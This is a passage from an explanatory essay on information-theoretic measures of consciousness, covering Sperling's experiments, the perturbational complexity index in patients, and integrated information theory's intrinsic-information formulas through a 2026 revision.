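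Knight uses the frame to argue that the brain cannot be a digital computer. At 15 frames per second, a 100-year life contains 47.3 billion frames, or 9.46 × 10^15 bits, about 3.4 times his estimate of what the brain's synapses can store. At 25,500 bits per frame, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^15 bits, which is within that estimate.

The argument also assumes that the brain has to store every frame, because each experience depends on all the earlier ones. But a state can depend on a long history without recording it. Suppose a lamp switches between on and off each time a tossed coin lands heads. After a thousand tosses, the lamp's state depends on every toss but carries only one bit.

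### How much do people see at a glance?

Experiments on brief images come closer to measuring what a person experiences at one moment. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people arrays of letters, for example three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. When asked for all the letters, they could report only about four. In other trials, a high, medium or low tone just after the array disappeared indicated which row to report, and they named about three of the four letters in that row. Since they did not know in advance which row it would be, Sperling inferred that about nine of the twelve letters were still available when the tone sounded. When the tone came a second later, this estimate fell to little more than four.

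If each letter is equally likely to be any of 21 consonants, it carries 4.39 bits. Full reports then contain about 18 bits, while the cued reports imply that about 40 were briefly available. The 40 bits fall within the range of 30 to 60 bits per glimpse that *Searching for the Majority* gives for visual attention. The same paper puts the limit of the conscious mind at 50 bits per second. People move their eyes about three times a second, so even 30 bits per glimpse is 90 bits per second. The paper's two estimates are compatible only if much of what attention selects never becomes conscious, or if successive glimpses largely repeat one another.

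Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher argued in "What Is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?" (2016) that people see more than a handful of objects but far less than they think. In their view, a glance gives a few objects in detail and a statistical summary of everything else, such as its average colour or texture. A summary contains less information than the details. If each of twelve patches can have any of 32 equally likely colours, specifying all of them takes 60 bits, while specifying their average as one of 32 values takes at most 5. Cohen and two other colleagues later tested the idea in virtual reality, gradually removing the colour from the edges of the scene while people looked around. Almost a third failed to notice even when less than 5% of the display was still in colour.

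In "Are We Underestimating the Richness of Visual Experience?" (2017), Andrew Haun and three colleagues, including Tononi, replied that the low limit comes from the experiments. The answer to a yes/no question carries at most one bit, no matter how much the person saw. Haun and his colleagues called for experiments that let people report their experience more broadly.

Qianchen, Gallagher and Tsuchiya (2022) developed such a method, called the massive report paradigm. Participants briefly saw a photograph of a natural scene and then judged whether small patches came from it. No photograph or patch appeared twice for the same person, so participants could not prepare for particular questions. They were right more than 80% of the time. Subtler changes to individual objects were harder to judge, and the difficulty depended on the object's size and whether it suited the scene.

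The accuracy of a single judgment does not determine how much a person saw. If half the patches belong to the photograph and both kinds of error are equally common, an answer that is right 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits. A hundred such answers would carry 28 bits if they were about independent features of one photograph, and a thousand would carry 280. But the features are not independent, so someone who saw only that the picture showed a beach could accept a patch of sand and reject a piece of sofa. If there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of scene, recognizing the beach takes only about 10 bits, yet it helps to answer many questions about patches.

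### Is experience richer than report?

These results leave open whether people experience more than they can report. Block thinks they do. Sperling's participants said they had seen all the letters, and they could report most of any row if the tone came soon enough. In Block's view, they experienced all or almost all the letters in detail, but most of the detail faded before they could report it.

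Defenders of sparse experience explain the same results differently. Participants might see letter-like shapes everywhere but experience the specific letters of a row only after the tone directs their attention to it. The other letters would remain available unconsciously for a fraction of a second. Under both accounts, people should report about three letters from the chosen row, so the number of letters alone cannot show which account is right.

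Zheng and Meister side with the sparse view and call the feeling of detail everywhere an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, but people can look wherever they like and find detail there, so they assume they saw it all along. Readers can test how limited sharp vision is by fixing their eyes on one letter of a page and counting how many letters they can recognize on either side. Zheng and Meister also suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the scene in front of them.

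The letter test is the stronger evidence because it measures what people can see at the time, whereas guests with their eyes closed may have forgotten what they saw. But the letter test shows only that experience is less precise at the edges of vision. A blurred field with a different colour in each of many places could still carry much more information than a short list of objects.

The disagreement is partly about what could count as evidence. Researchers learn what people experience from what they say and do, so they cannot observe an experience that leaves no trace in behaviour. The sparse view follows almost directly if only reportable states are conscious, but if forgotten or inaccessible states can also be conscious, limits on report don't show that experience is equally limited. Some reject the division between two kinds of consciousness. *From structure to experience* treats richness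 as one dimension of a single conscious activity, not as a property of a separate kind of consciousness that exceeds access.

### Richness and ineffability as amounts of information

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, try to define the terms of this dispute mathematically. They define the richness of experience as the amount of information in a conscious state, and its ineffability as the amount lost on the way to memory or speech. If S is the experience and M is what the person says about it,

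richness = H(S)

ineffability = H(S|M) = H(S) - I(S;M).

Ineffability is a matter of degree when measured as the information lost between an experience and its description. Suppose a person can have 1,024 equally likely experiences of faces. The richness of these experiences is 10 bits. If memory sorts them into 64 equal groups and preserves only the group, it retains 6 bits and loses 4. If the person's vocabulary then allows only eight descriptions, each covering eight of these groups, speech conveys 3 bits and the ineffability is 7 bits.

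Ji and colleagues explain the loss with a model of working memory, which holds information for a few seconds. As in Tegmark's model, its activity settles into attractors. Many paths lead to the same attractor, so the attractor carries less information than the path. The model assumes that only the attractor affects speech and long-term memory. Speech therefore cannot recover details of the path that are missing from the attractor, so it loses at least as much information about the experience as the attractor does.

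The model also explains how people could know that they have lost information. An attractor might represent how many paths lead to it, much as someone might forget the items on a list but remember that it was long. After a tone in Sperling's experiment, working memory could contain the letters of one row, the layout of the array and an estimate of how much was missing. The person could correctly report having taken in more letters than they could name.

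For communication between people, Ji and colleagues prefer Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a state. They imagine that whenever Alice thinks about tennis, Bob almost always thinks about Beethoven. One can then statistically infer her thought from his, so the conditional entropy is low, even though the two thoughts have little in common. Reconstructing Alice's thought from Bob's without knowing about the correlation still takes a long program. They argue that the program is usually shorter when two brains are more alike, which is why people find it easier to share experiences with those who resemble them.

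These definitions explain how a purely physical process could produce experiences that people cannot fully describe. A limited vocabulary is enough to make an experience ineffable, so ineffability alone is not evidence of anything non-physical. The definitions do not explain why there is an experience at all. The model assumes that brain activity determines an experience S, which Chalmers could accept as a law of nature.

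The model also does not settle whether experience is richer than report. Ji and colleagues prove that the path carries more information than the attractor, but this makes experience richer than memory only if experience includes some of the extra detail. They say explicitly that the model allows experience to depend on the whole path or on the attractor alone. If it depends on the attractor alone, no information would be lost between experience and working memory, although a lot could still be lost in putting the experience into words.

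Another problem with defining richness as entropy is that entropy measures how unpredictable a state is, not how detailed it is. If a prisoner only ever sees one of two elaborate tapestries, each half of the time, and nothing else in the prisoner's experience varies, its richness is 1 bit, however many figures the tapestries contain. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is unrelated to the content of individual states. Kolmogorov complexity would give each tapestry a high value, but it would give random visual noise an even higher one. It also applies only to a description, so someone has to decide whether the description includes every thread or only what the prisoner notices.

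### Does an experience determine its own alternatives?

In the experiments, the task determines the alternatives. A typist chooses among keys, and one of Sperling's participants chooses among letters. An experience comes with no such task. When someone hears middle C on a piano, the alternatives might be the piano's 88 notes, which would give log2 88 ≈ 6.46 bits if they were equally likely. They might also be all the sounds the person could hear, or all the experiences the person could have.

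Counting every possible experience as an alternative seems the least arbitrary choice, but it makes the information in a sound depend on unrelated senses. If a listener loses the sense of smell overnight, far fewer experiences are possible, so hearing middle C rules out fewer alternatives and carries fewer bits, even though the note may sound exactly as it did before. Counting only sounds as alternatives avoids this result, but that restriction then has to be justified.

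Maguire and colleagues, following Tononi, suggest that alternatives matter to the experience itself. They argue that if everything in the world were the same shade of red, calling an object red would mean nothing. The word would indeed no longer distinguish one object from another, but it does not follow that the colour would look any different. A creature that could see only one colour might have an experience unlike ours of red, though that would need a separate argument.

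Probabilities are even harder to find in an experience. Suppose half of what a person sees in a forest is green, but only a sixteenth is green after they move to a desert. The surprisal of green rises from 1 bit to 4 bits. A green leaf may now be more surprising, but its colour need not look any more specific than it did in the forest.

Experiences seem to include some relations to alternatives. Orange looks closer to red than to blue, and one note sounds higher than another. These relations give a reason to group orange with other colours rather than with notes or smells. But they do not determine how many other colours there are or how likely each one is, and the number of bits depends on both.

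## Does a higher level of consciousness go with more information?

An amount of information might measure how conscious a person is, even if nobody can say how many bits an experience of orange carries. Researchers call this the level of consciousness. It is high when someone is awake, whatever they are conscious of, and very low or absent in dreamless sleep. A single number could describe this level, though it cannot describe what an experience is like. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) separates the question of how conscious someone is from the question of what their experience is like, and uses an amount of information to answer only the first.

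### The photodiode

Tononi asks the reader to imagine facing a blank screen that switches on and off, and saying "light" or "dark" each time. Next to the reader, a photodiode (a simple light sensor) beeps when the screen lights up. The person and the photodiode distinguish light from dark equally well, but presumably only the person sees anything.

The photodiode has two possible states, so when the screen goes dark, the photodiode rules out one alternative and generates 1 bit. A person who sees darkness rules out light and also every frame of every film that anyone could ever make, because each would have put the person in a different state. *Qualia*, a later paper on the theory, adds a checkerboard, a blue screen and any accompanying sound to the list. These alternatives count whether or not the person thinks of them.

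The size of this difference depends on which probabilities one uses. If the screen's two states are equally likely and nothing else in the person's experience varies, the person's experiences during the test have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as the photodiode's. To get a larger number, Tononi has to count every state the person could enter, however unlikely it is during the test. The result describes the person's whole repertoire, so it is the same whether the person sees darkness, a beach or a face. That suits a measure of the level of consciousness, which should not change whenever the person looks at something else.

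*The Problem with Phi* objects that Tononi's argument relies on a principle supported only by intuition, "information exclusion", which holds that what is absent from an experience may matter more to consciousness than what is present. The photodiode case shows that a large repertoire could be what matters, but it leaves other explanations open. A person differs from a photodiode in having memories, emotions and a living body, and any of these might explain why only the person sees the light.

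### The camera

Tononi himself holds that a large repertoire of states is not enough for consciousness. He imagines a digital camera whose sensor chip has a million photodiodes, each with two states. The chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which corresponds to 1,000,000 bits, and would enter a different state for every frame of every film. Yet he thinks nobody would believe the camera is conscious.

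Tononi attributes the difference to the photodiodes not affecting one another. If someone cut the chip into a million pieces, each photodiode would respond to light exactly as before. But cutting a brain's connections has disastrous effects. He argues that when surgeons separate the two hemispheres, they produce two subjects of experience, each with a smaller repertoire than the original person.

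Entropy cannot distinguish a camera chip made of separate photodiodes from a single integrated system. If all the chip's states are equally likely, its entropy is a million bits, 1 from each photodiode. An integrated system with the same number of equally likely states would also have an entropy of a million bits. Mutual information does not solve the problem either. When the camera points at an ordinary scene, neighbouring photodiodes usually agree, so each carries information about the other, but only because the same scene affects both.

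Tononi's solution, published in 2004, is to divide a system into two parts, replace the activity of one part with random noise, and calculate how much information the other part then carries about the noise. For the camera, the result is 0 bits no matter how the chip is divided. Integrated information theory now uses a different formula, but the new one still measures causes and effects.

Someone who thinks a thermostat could be conscious might not share the intuition about the camera. Even so, a million photodiodes that never interact would more plausibly have a million tiny experiences than one rich one. The camera example is therefore a good reason to doubt that the number of bits in a collection of parts measures the consciousness of the whole.

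In Tononi's theory, a system with even a small repertoire can be conscious. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes a photodiode with two elements, a detector and a "predictor" that stores the detector's last state and makes the detector more sensitive to light. Under the theory, this device is "minimally conscious" because its two elements affect each other.

### How Lempel-Ziv complexity works

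Nobody can list all the states a human brain could enter, so researchers estimate how varied its activity is. They usually use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how hard a string of digits is to compress.

One version of the algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into pieces. Each piece ends as soon as it forms a sequence that has not occurred earlier in the string, and the complexity is the number of pieces. The three strings below each contain eight 0s and eight 1s:

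| String | Pieces | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000011111111 | 0 · 00000001 · 1111111 | 3 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0010111010011010 | 0 · 01 · 011 · 1010 · 0110 · 10 | 6 |

If we calculate entropy only from the proportion of 1s, all three strings have 1 bit per digit. Lempel-Ziv complexity also depends on the order of the digits, so it is lower for the two regular strings. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* explains that, for a very long string, this complexity becomes proportional to the entropy of the process that generates the string, if the process behaves consistently over time.

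Researchers must convert a brain signal into 0s and 1s before they can apply the measure. *LSD reconfigures cortical dynamics through faster brain rhythms and increased fractal dimension* describes the usual method of writing 1 when the signal is above its average and 0 otherwise, though the result depends on the threshold chosen.

### The perturbational complexity index

Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, combined Lempel-Ziv complexity with Tononi's idea of intervening in a system. Their perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how complex the brain's response is to a magnetic pulse. They calculate it in five steps:

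1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which activates a small area of the cortex. This is transcranial magnetic stimulation. The researchers repeat the pulse 150 times or more.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) for 300 milliseconds after each pulse. Averaging the recordings removes most of the activity that has nothing to do with the pulse.
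3. A computer model estimates which places in the cortex produced the response. A statistical test then gives a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, containing 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and 0 elsewhere.
4. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm counts the distinct patterns in the table.
5. The researchers divide the count by the number of patterns expected in a random table with the same proportion of 1s.

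If the table has n entries, c distinct patterns and an entropy of H bits per entry, calculated from its proportion of 1s, then

PCI = c × log2 n / (n × H).

PCI is a ratio, not a number of bits. A highly regular response scores close to 0 and a random table close to 1.

A response can be simple because it stays near the coil, leaving mostly 0s in the table, or because it spreads widely but makes every area do the same thing. Casali and colleagues found both in one volunteer. A pulse during wakefulness set off a varied chain of activity across the cortex, with a PCI of 0.51. The same pulse during non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep, caused a brief local response with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse made large parts of the sleeping cortex respond, but so uniformly that PCI rose only to 0.23.

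The review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes a related loss of variety. In waking people, areas near the front of the brain respond to a magnetic pulse with faster oscillations than areas near the back. These differences disappear in non-REM sleep and in the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness.

### Accuracy in patients

Casali and colleagues compared healthy volunteers with brain-injured patients. Some patients were in a vegetative state, and others were in a minimally conscious state, in which people show limited but definite signs of awareness. Two had locked-in syndrome and were fully aware but could communicate only with their eyes.

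| Condition | PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Anaesthesia or deep sedation (three drugs) | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state (6 patients) | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |

PCI does not simply measure whether people respond to their surroundings. One volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep, when vivid dreams are common, and reported a dream on waking.

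Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, looked for the best cut-off in 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 classified all of them correctly, but this somewhat overstates its accuracy because the researchers chose it to fit the same people. They then applied it to patients who could not communicate. It classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state as conscious.

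*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* tested the same cut-off on a new sample. The cut-off identified 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients (92%), but with so few patients the true rate could be as low as about 60%. Of 11 patients in a vegetative state, 4 scored above the cut-off.

Together, the two studies found high scores in 13 of 54 patients who showed no sign of awareness. These patients may be conscious but unable to show it, or PCI may be wrong about them, and nobody can check by asking them. Results from dreamers support the first explanation, because dreamers are also unresponsive but can later report what they experienced. But a cut-off that works for healthy sleepers may not work for every kind of brain injury. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because Casali and colleagues warn that PCI may be inaccurate if the pulse hits damaged tissue.

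Researchers have recently begun to use PCI soon after an injury, when families and doctors may have to decide whether to continue treatment. In *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit*, Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues (2026) describe a critically ill patient whose other tests, including brain scans, suggested a vegetative state. They conclude that PCI may detect signs of consciousness that those tests miss. The case shows that PCI is practical in intensive care, but one patient is too few to show how often its results are correct.

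These results favour Tononi's combination of variety and interaction over the amount of information alone. Disturbing one photodiode in his camera would not affect the rest of the chip, so this kind of test would not detect the chip's million bits. But PCI does not measure integrated information as his theory defines it. Any theory on which consciousness requires distant areas of the cortex to influence one another in varied ways would predict much the same results.

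### Diversity without a pulse

Researchers can also calculate Lempel-Ziv complexity from the brain's spontaneous activity, which takes only a recording. *Ketamine and sleep modulate neural complexity dynamics in cats* summarizes earlier findings that complexity falls under anaesthesia and in non-REM sleep, and that in REM sleep it lies between its non-REM and waking levels. In *Discriminative power of diverse nonlinear EEG dynamics across consciousness states*, patients in a vegetative state had lower complexity at rest than healthy people, while minimally conscious patients had nearly normal values.

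A drop in complexity may reflect little more than a slowing of the brain's rhythms. In deep sleep, slow waves dominate the EEG. A slow wave stays above its average and then below it for long stretches, which produces long runs of 1s and 0s that compress well.

*Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* reports that the psychedelic drugs ketamine, LSD and psilocybin all raised the diversity of the brain's magnetic signals above its normal waking level. It would be odd to conclude that LSD makes a person more awake, or more definitely conscious. A common suggestion is that the drugs widen the range of a person's experiences, in which case diversity would depend on the contents of consciousness as well as its level.

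In *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020) gave ten volunteers ketamine in doses too small to cause anaesthesia. The diversity of their spontaneous EEG activity rose, but their PCI did not. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* also found no significant change in PCI after psilocybin, although the average was slightly higher than after a placebo. These findings fit the idea that psychedelics change what people experience without raising their level of consciousness, but with samples this small, the researchers could easily have missed a modest increase.

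The results for psychedelics also depend on the recording method. *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy* cites five studies of electrical or magnetic signals that found higher Lempel-Ziv complexity. Results from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, are less consistent. One earlier fMRI study found that LSD increased the spatial complexity of brain activity but psilocybin did not. Another measure, based on how the brain moves between patterns of activity, showed no significant effect of either drug in the original study's data, but in the new analysis it rose with the effects of psilocybin under nearly every way of processing the scans.

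### Television static

Static on an untuned television illustrates the difference between the amount of information in a picture and what a person sees. Suppose the screen is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each independently black or white with equal probability. There are 2^10,000 equally likely frames, so each carries 10,000 bits. This is the maximum entropy for black-and-white pictures on this grid, because entropy is greatest when all states are equally likely. If each pixel instead matched the one before it with probability 0.9, like the patches of a visual field considered earlier, the average would be about 4,690 bits per frame.

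Two frames of static typically differ in about 5,000 of their 10,000 pixels, yet they look alike. Two pictures of a face, one smiling and one frowning, might differ in only a few hundred pixels and look obviously different.

This does not prove that experiences of static carry little information. The 10,000 bits belong to the picture, and someone who thinks amounts matter can argue for counting experiences instead. If every frame of static produces the same experience, a viewer who sees nothing else gains no information from having it. But perhaps each frame produces a slightly different experience, and the details fade before viewers can compare them, as Block thinks they do for Sperling's letters.

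### Brain responses to films and static

In *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* (2015), Boly, Sasai, Tononi and colleagues used static to test whether the variety of brain responses follows the variety of experiences or the variety of pictures. They scanned six people with fMRI as they watched three versions of a four-minute clip from Charlie Chaplin's *City Lights*: the original, one with its four-second segments in random order, and one with the pixels of every frame shuffled to make static. The participants saw each version 30 times so that the researchers could keep only the responses that recurred at the same point in each showing.

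| | Film | Scrambled film | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity of the pictures | 1,356 | 1,773 | 2,976 |
| Complexity of brain responses, compared with a black screen | 0.995 | 0.819 | 0.593 |
| Complexity of brain responses, compared with each version's own average | 1 | 0.474 | 0.051 |

The brain figures are averages, with each person's highest value set to 1. Brain responses became less complex from film to static, even though the pictures became more complex. All six participants showed this order when the researchers compared activity with the average for each version.

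The contrast with static is weaker evidence than it looks. The scanner took one image every 1.1 seconds, while about 33 frames of static went by, so it could not have recorded a separate response to each frame. Static also activated far less of the brain than the film did, which by itself tends to lower the complexity of the responses. Unlike Casali's group, Boly and colleagues did not correct for the total amount of activity. The contrast between the two versions of the film avoids most of these problems. Both versions contained the same scenes and activated the brain about equally, but the original produced more varied responses, perhaps because viewers could follow the story.

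Mensen, Marshall and Tononi (2017), in *EEG Differentiation Analysis and Stimulus Set Meaningfulness*, dealt with the problem of speed by showing nine people still images for one second each and recording their EEG. Seven of the ten sets of images were photographs of subjects such as animals, cars or food. The other three were coloured static, overlapping disks, and photographs scrambled into blurs with no recognizable objects. The researchers treated the response to each image, across 257 channels and 800 milliseconds, as a point in a high-dimensional space, and measured the average distance between the points for images in the same set.

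Responses to different photographs were further apart than responses to different meaningless images. The difference was significant for the group and, with all channels included, for six of the nine participants individually. Pixel-by-pixel differences between the images did not predict the distances. Differences in brightness and contrast did, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for them. Participants rated how distinct the images in each set were, and these ratings also predicted the distances.

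Both experiments therefore suggest that brain responses vary more when experiences vary more, even if the pictures vary less. They do not show that the level of consciousness rises with diversity, because the participants were awake throughout. Someone who watches static for four minutes has monotonous experiences but does not become less conscious. This is another reason to doubt that the diversity of brain activity measures only the level of consciousness.

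### Equal diversity, different experiences

The evidence from sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury supports using PCI as a sign of whether someone is conscious, but it is weaker support for the idea that each increase in PCI means more consciousness. Scores in healthy, waking people range from 0.44 to 0.67, and nobody has shown that those with higher scores are more conscious. The correlation also doesn't show that consciousness consists of complexity, because whatever makes a brain conscious might also make its responses complex.

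We can also learn little from complexity about what a person is experiencing. If we swap the 0s and 1s in 0010111010011010, we get 1101000101100101, which has the same Lempel-Ziv complexity. If 1 stands for activity, the swap makes every active moment inactive and vice versa. The complexity stays the same because the algorithm counts patterns regardless of what the digits represent.

The score also doesn't depend on which places in the brain the digits describe. Before compressing the table of responses, Casali and colleagues sort its rows by how active they are, not by where in the cortex they come from. If one pulse caused a pattern of activity in visual areas and another caused the same pattern in auditory areas, the sorted tables and their scores would be identical.

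This insensitivity to content is an advantage in a measure of the level of consciousness. Casali and colleagues found that PCI in alert volunteers did not depend on whether their eyes were open or closed. A doctor can therefore use the index without knowing what a patient is looking at, but cannot use it to tell whether the patient is seeing a face or listening to a voice in the dark.

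## How does integrated information theory measure specificity?

Integrated information theory (IIT) uses a number for how conscious a system is and a structure for what its experience is like, whereas a complexity score is a single number. IIT keeps Shannon's idea that a state is informative because it rules out alternatives. Since 2020, however, Tononi and his colleagues have measured this specificity with their own formula, in which adding noisy parts can lower the total.

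### A number and a shape

David Balduzzi and Tononi worked out both halves of the theory in *Qualia* (2009), starting with the numerical measure. Suppose a photodiode consists of a sensor and a detector, and the detector turns on if the sensor was on a moment earlier. The pair could have been in any of four states. If the detector is on now, the sensor must have been on, which leaves two possibilities. By the same formula as in the card game, the current state gives log2(4/2) = 1 bit of information about the system's previous state.

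Integrated information, written Φ (phi), is the portion of this amount that the system's parts do not account for separately. Balduzzi and Tononi compare two systems of four elements. In each, the current state could have come from only one of 16 possible previous states, which gives 4 bits. The first system consists of two unconnected pairs, which together account for all 4 bits, so Φ is zero, as it is for the camera chip. In the second, elements in one part affect elements in another however the system is divided. The parts account for all but 2 bits, so Φ is 2 bits.

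The number of bits a state carries does not show how it differs from each of its alternatives. Balduzzi and Tononi contrast a binary counter, which can show 00, 01, 10 or 11, with a device that only detects 11. If the four numbers are equally likely, 11 carries 2 bits in either device. But the detector treats the other three numbers alike, while the counter distinguishes 11 from 10 by the second digit, from 01 by the first, and from 00 by both. A photodiode's mechanism specifies even less, since nothing in it determines whether its two states stand for light and dark or for hot and cold.

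To represent such differences, Balduzzi and Tononi describe how each part of a mechanism changes the probabilities of the system's states. Each change is an arrow from one set of probabilities to another, and together the arrows form a shape. In this version of the theory, the shape is the experience's quality, and its height, Φ, is the experience's quantity.

### The sealed room

The 2009 version of the theory calculated Φ with relative entropy, the average of log2(p/q) over all states, where q is a state's probability beforehand and p is its probability afterwards. In *A measure for intrinsic information* (2020), Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues argued that this average suits an engineer who can see the whole communication channel, but does not suit a part of a brain.

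They imagine someone sealed in a room with a screen that shows incoming symbols and a keyboard for passing them on. There are three rooms to choose from:

1. One reliable wire enters the room, and the screen shows a dot or a dash.
2. Eight reliable wires enter, and the screen shows one of 256 characters.
3. Eight wires enter and the screen shows one of 256 characters, but only one wire is reliable. The other seven carry random noise.

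The second room is clearly the best. An engineer would rank the other two equally, because a suitable code could get one bit per symbol through either. But the person in the third room doesn't know which wire is reliable and has to pass on whole characters, of which only one in 128 is correct. In the first room, eight dots and dashes are enough to spell out one correct character.

Barbosa and colleagues wanted a measure that would rank the first room above the third. Let q be the probability of a state by chance, and p its probability given the symbol on the screen. They set three conditions:

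1. Causality: the measure is zero only if p = q for every state.
2. Specificity: the measure is the largest value that some function f(p, q) takes for any single state, rather than an average over states.
3. Intrinsicality: adding an independent, noiseless choice adds its amount to the total. Adding a purely random choice among m states divides the total by m.

Only one formula meets all three conditions. In a noiseless choice, the selected state has p = 1, so the first half of the third condition requires f(1, q₁q₂) = f(1, q₁) + f(1, q₂). As with Shannon's measure, a continuous function with this property must be a logarithm, so f(1, q) = -log2 q if we choose the unit suitably.

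The second half covers noisy choices. Adding m random alternatives divides both p and q by m, and it must also divide the amount by m:

f(p/m, q/m) = f(p, q)/m.

The amount therefore shrinks in proportion when p and q shrink together. We can start from a noiseless choice with a chance probability of q/p and scale both probabilities down by a factor of p, which gives

f(p, q) = p × f(1, q/p) = p log2(p/q).

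Causality excludes the trivial solution in which f is always zero. The resulting measure, the intrinsic difference, is the largest value of p log2(p/q) over all states. The logarithm measures how far a state's probability exceeds chance, and the factor p lowers the result if the state is still unlikely. Because the result is not an ordinary number of bits, Barbosa and colleagues call its unit the "ibit", for intrinsic bit. The first room scores 1 ibit, the second scores 8, and the third scores 1/128 × log2 2, or about 0.008.

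### Why noisy parts do not add up

When one of n equally likely states is selected without noise, p = 1 and q = 1/n, so the intrinsic difference is log2 n, the same as the Shannon information. For example, a card drawn from a full pack of 52 and seen clearly gives 5.70 ibits.

Noise makes the two measures diverge. Suppose a unit makes one of four equally likely states half likely, while the other three share the remaining probability equally. Its intrinsic difference is 1/2 × log2 2 = 0.5 ibits. Two such independent units together still give only 0.5, and further units lower the total:

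| Units | p for the favoured combination | q by chance | log2(p/q) | Intrinsic difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 4 | 0.25 |

Relative entropy is 0.21 bits for one unit and exactly twice that for two. The logarithm in the fourth column also grows by the same amount with each new unit, but it is multiplied by p, the probability of the favoured combination. Because p shrinks with each new unit, the product eventually falls.

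If the wires are unreliable, adding more of them therefore increases intrinsic information only up to a point. When each wire is correct about 88% of the time, Barbosa and colleagues calculate 0.72 ibits for one wire, 2.41 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. Relative entropy would keep rising with every added wire. Barbosa and colleagues think a neuron is in the same position as the person in the room, because it cannot share an error-correcting code with the cells that send it signals.

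The argument assumes that the receiver must treat each symbol as indivisible. In the third room the reliable wire still delivers its bit, and a device connected to that wire alone could use it. IIT allows for this at a later stage, when it considers subsets of a system's units separately.

### From a state to a structure

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, built the new measure into a complete version of the theory. They start from five properties, or axioms, that they take to be true of every experience: it exists for its subject, it is specific, it is a unified whole, it has definite limits, and it has a structure. They then look for physical systems whose causes and effects have corresponding properties. The procedure has four steps:

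1. Take a set of units in its current state. Using the formula for intrinsic difference, find which of the set's own possible next states the current state specifies most strongly. A similar formula picks out a previous state.
2. Cut the set into parts by replacing some of its connections with noise, and calculate how much this weakens its hold on those two states. The loss at the set's weakest point is its integrated information, now written φs.
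3. Compare overlapping sets. The one with the highest φs is a "complex", and only complexes are conscious.
4. Within the complex, find the cause and effect that each subset of units specifies as a whole (a "distinction"), and the overlaps between these causes and effects ("relations").

The distinctions and relations together form the cause–effect structure, and the theory identifies the experience with this structure. Each distinction and relation has its own value of φ. In the 2023 version, Φ is the sum of these values and measures how much structure there is. The comparison of a whole with its parts, which gave Φ in 2009, now gives φs.

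The calculation gives every possible starting state equal weight, however often it occurs. Someone who moves from a forest to a desert sees green less often, which raises the surprisal of seeing green, but this change in frequency has no direct effect on φs or Φ.

Albantakis and colleagues show what the structure adds by comparing three devices that count eight coins and then open a gate. The devices behave identically and pass through eight internal states in a corresponding order, but each has three units wired in a different way. The first two both have a φs of 2 ibits, but their structures have different Φ values, 21.01 in one and 3.64 in the other. The third has a φs of zero and splits into three smaller complexes. If the eight internal states are equally likely, each state carries 3 bits of Shannon information in all three devices.

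Φ also depends on states the units could have taken but did not. In a system of five units, Φ was 22.26 with three units on. Turning one more unit off changed the structure and lowered Φ somewhat. Fixing that unit so that it could never turn on shrank the complex to four units and lowered Φ to 3.35, even though the unit was off in both cases.

### The 2026 revision

Until recently, perfectly reliable systems scored highest. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of four units whose current state fixes both its previous and next states. The system's intrinsic information before any cut is 4 ibits. Making one unit follow its rule only 60% of the time reduces this to 1.95 ibits.

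In April 2026, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi argued in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* that such systems should score zero. They consider a single unit that always copies its own state. An experimenter can switch it on or off and see that it stays that way. But if nobody interferes, a unit that is on can never be off. They conclude that it has no alternatives of its own, and so cannot make a difference to itself.

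The revised theory requires two quantities, where p is the probability of the specified state given the current one:

differentiation = -log2 p

specification = p log2(p/q).

Differentiation is the surprisal of the specified state, and specification is the earlier measure under a new name. Intrinsic information is whichever is smaller. For a unit that keeps its current state with probability p, and otherwise switches, the amounts are:

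| p | Differentiation | Specification | Intrinsic information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.763 | 0.152 |
| 1 (deterministic) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A random unit specifies nothing, a deterministic one has no alternatives, and the maximum lies between them.

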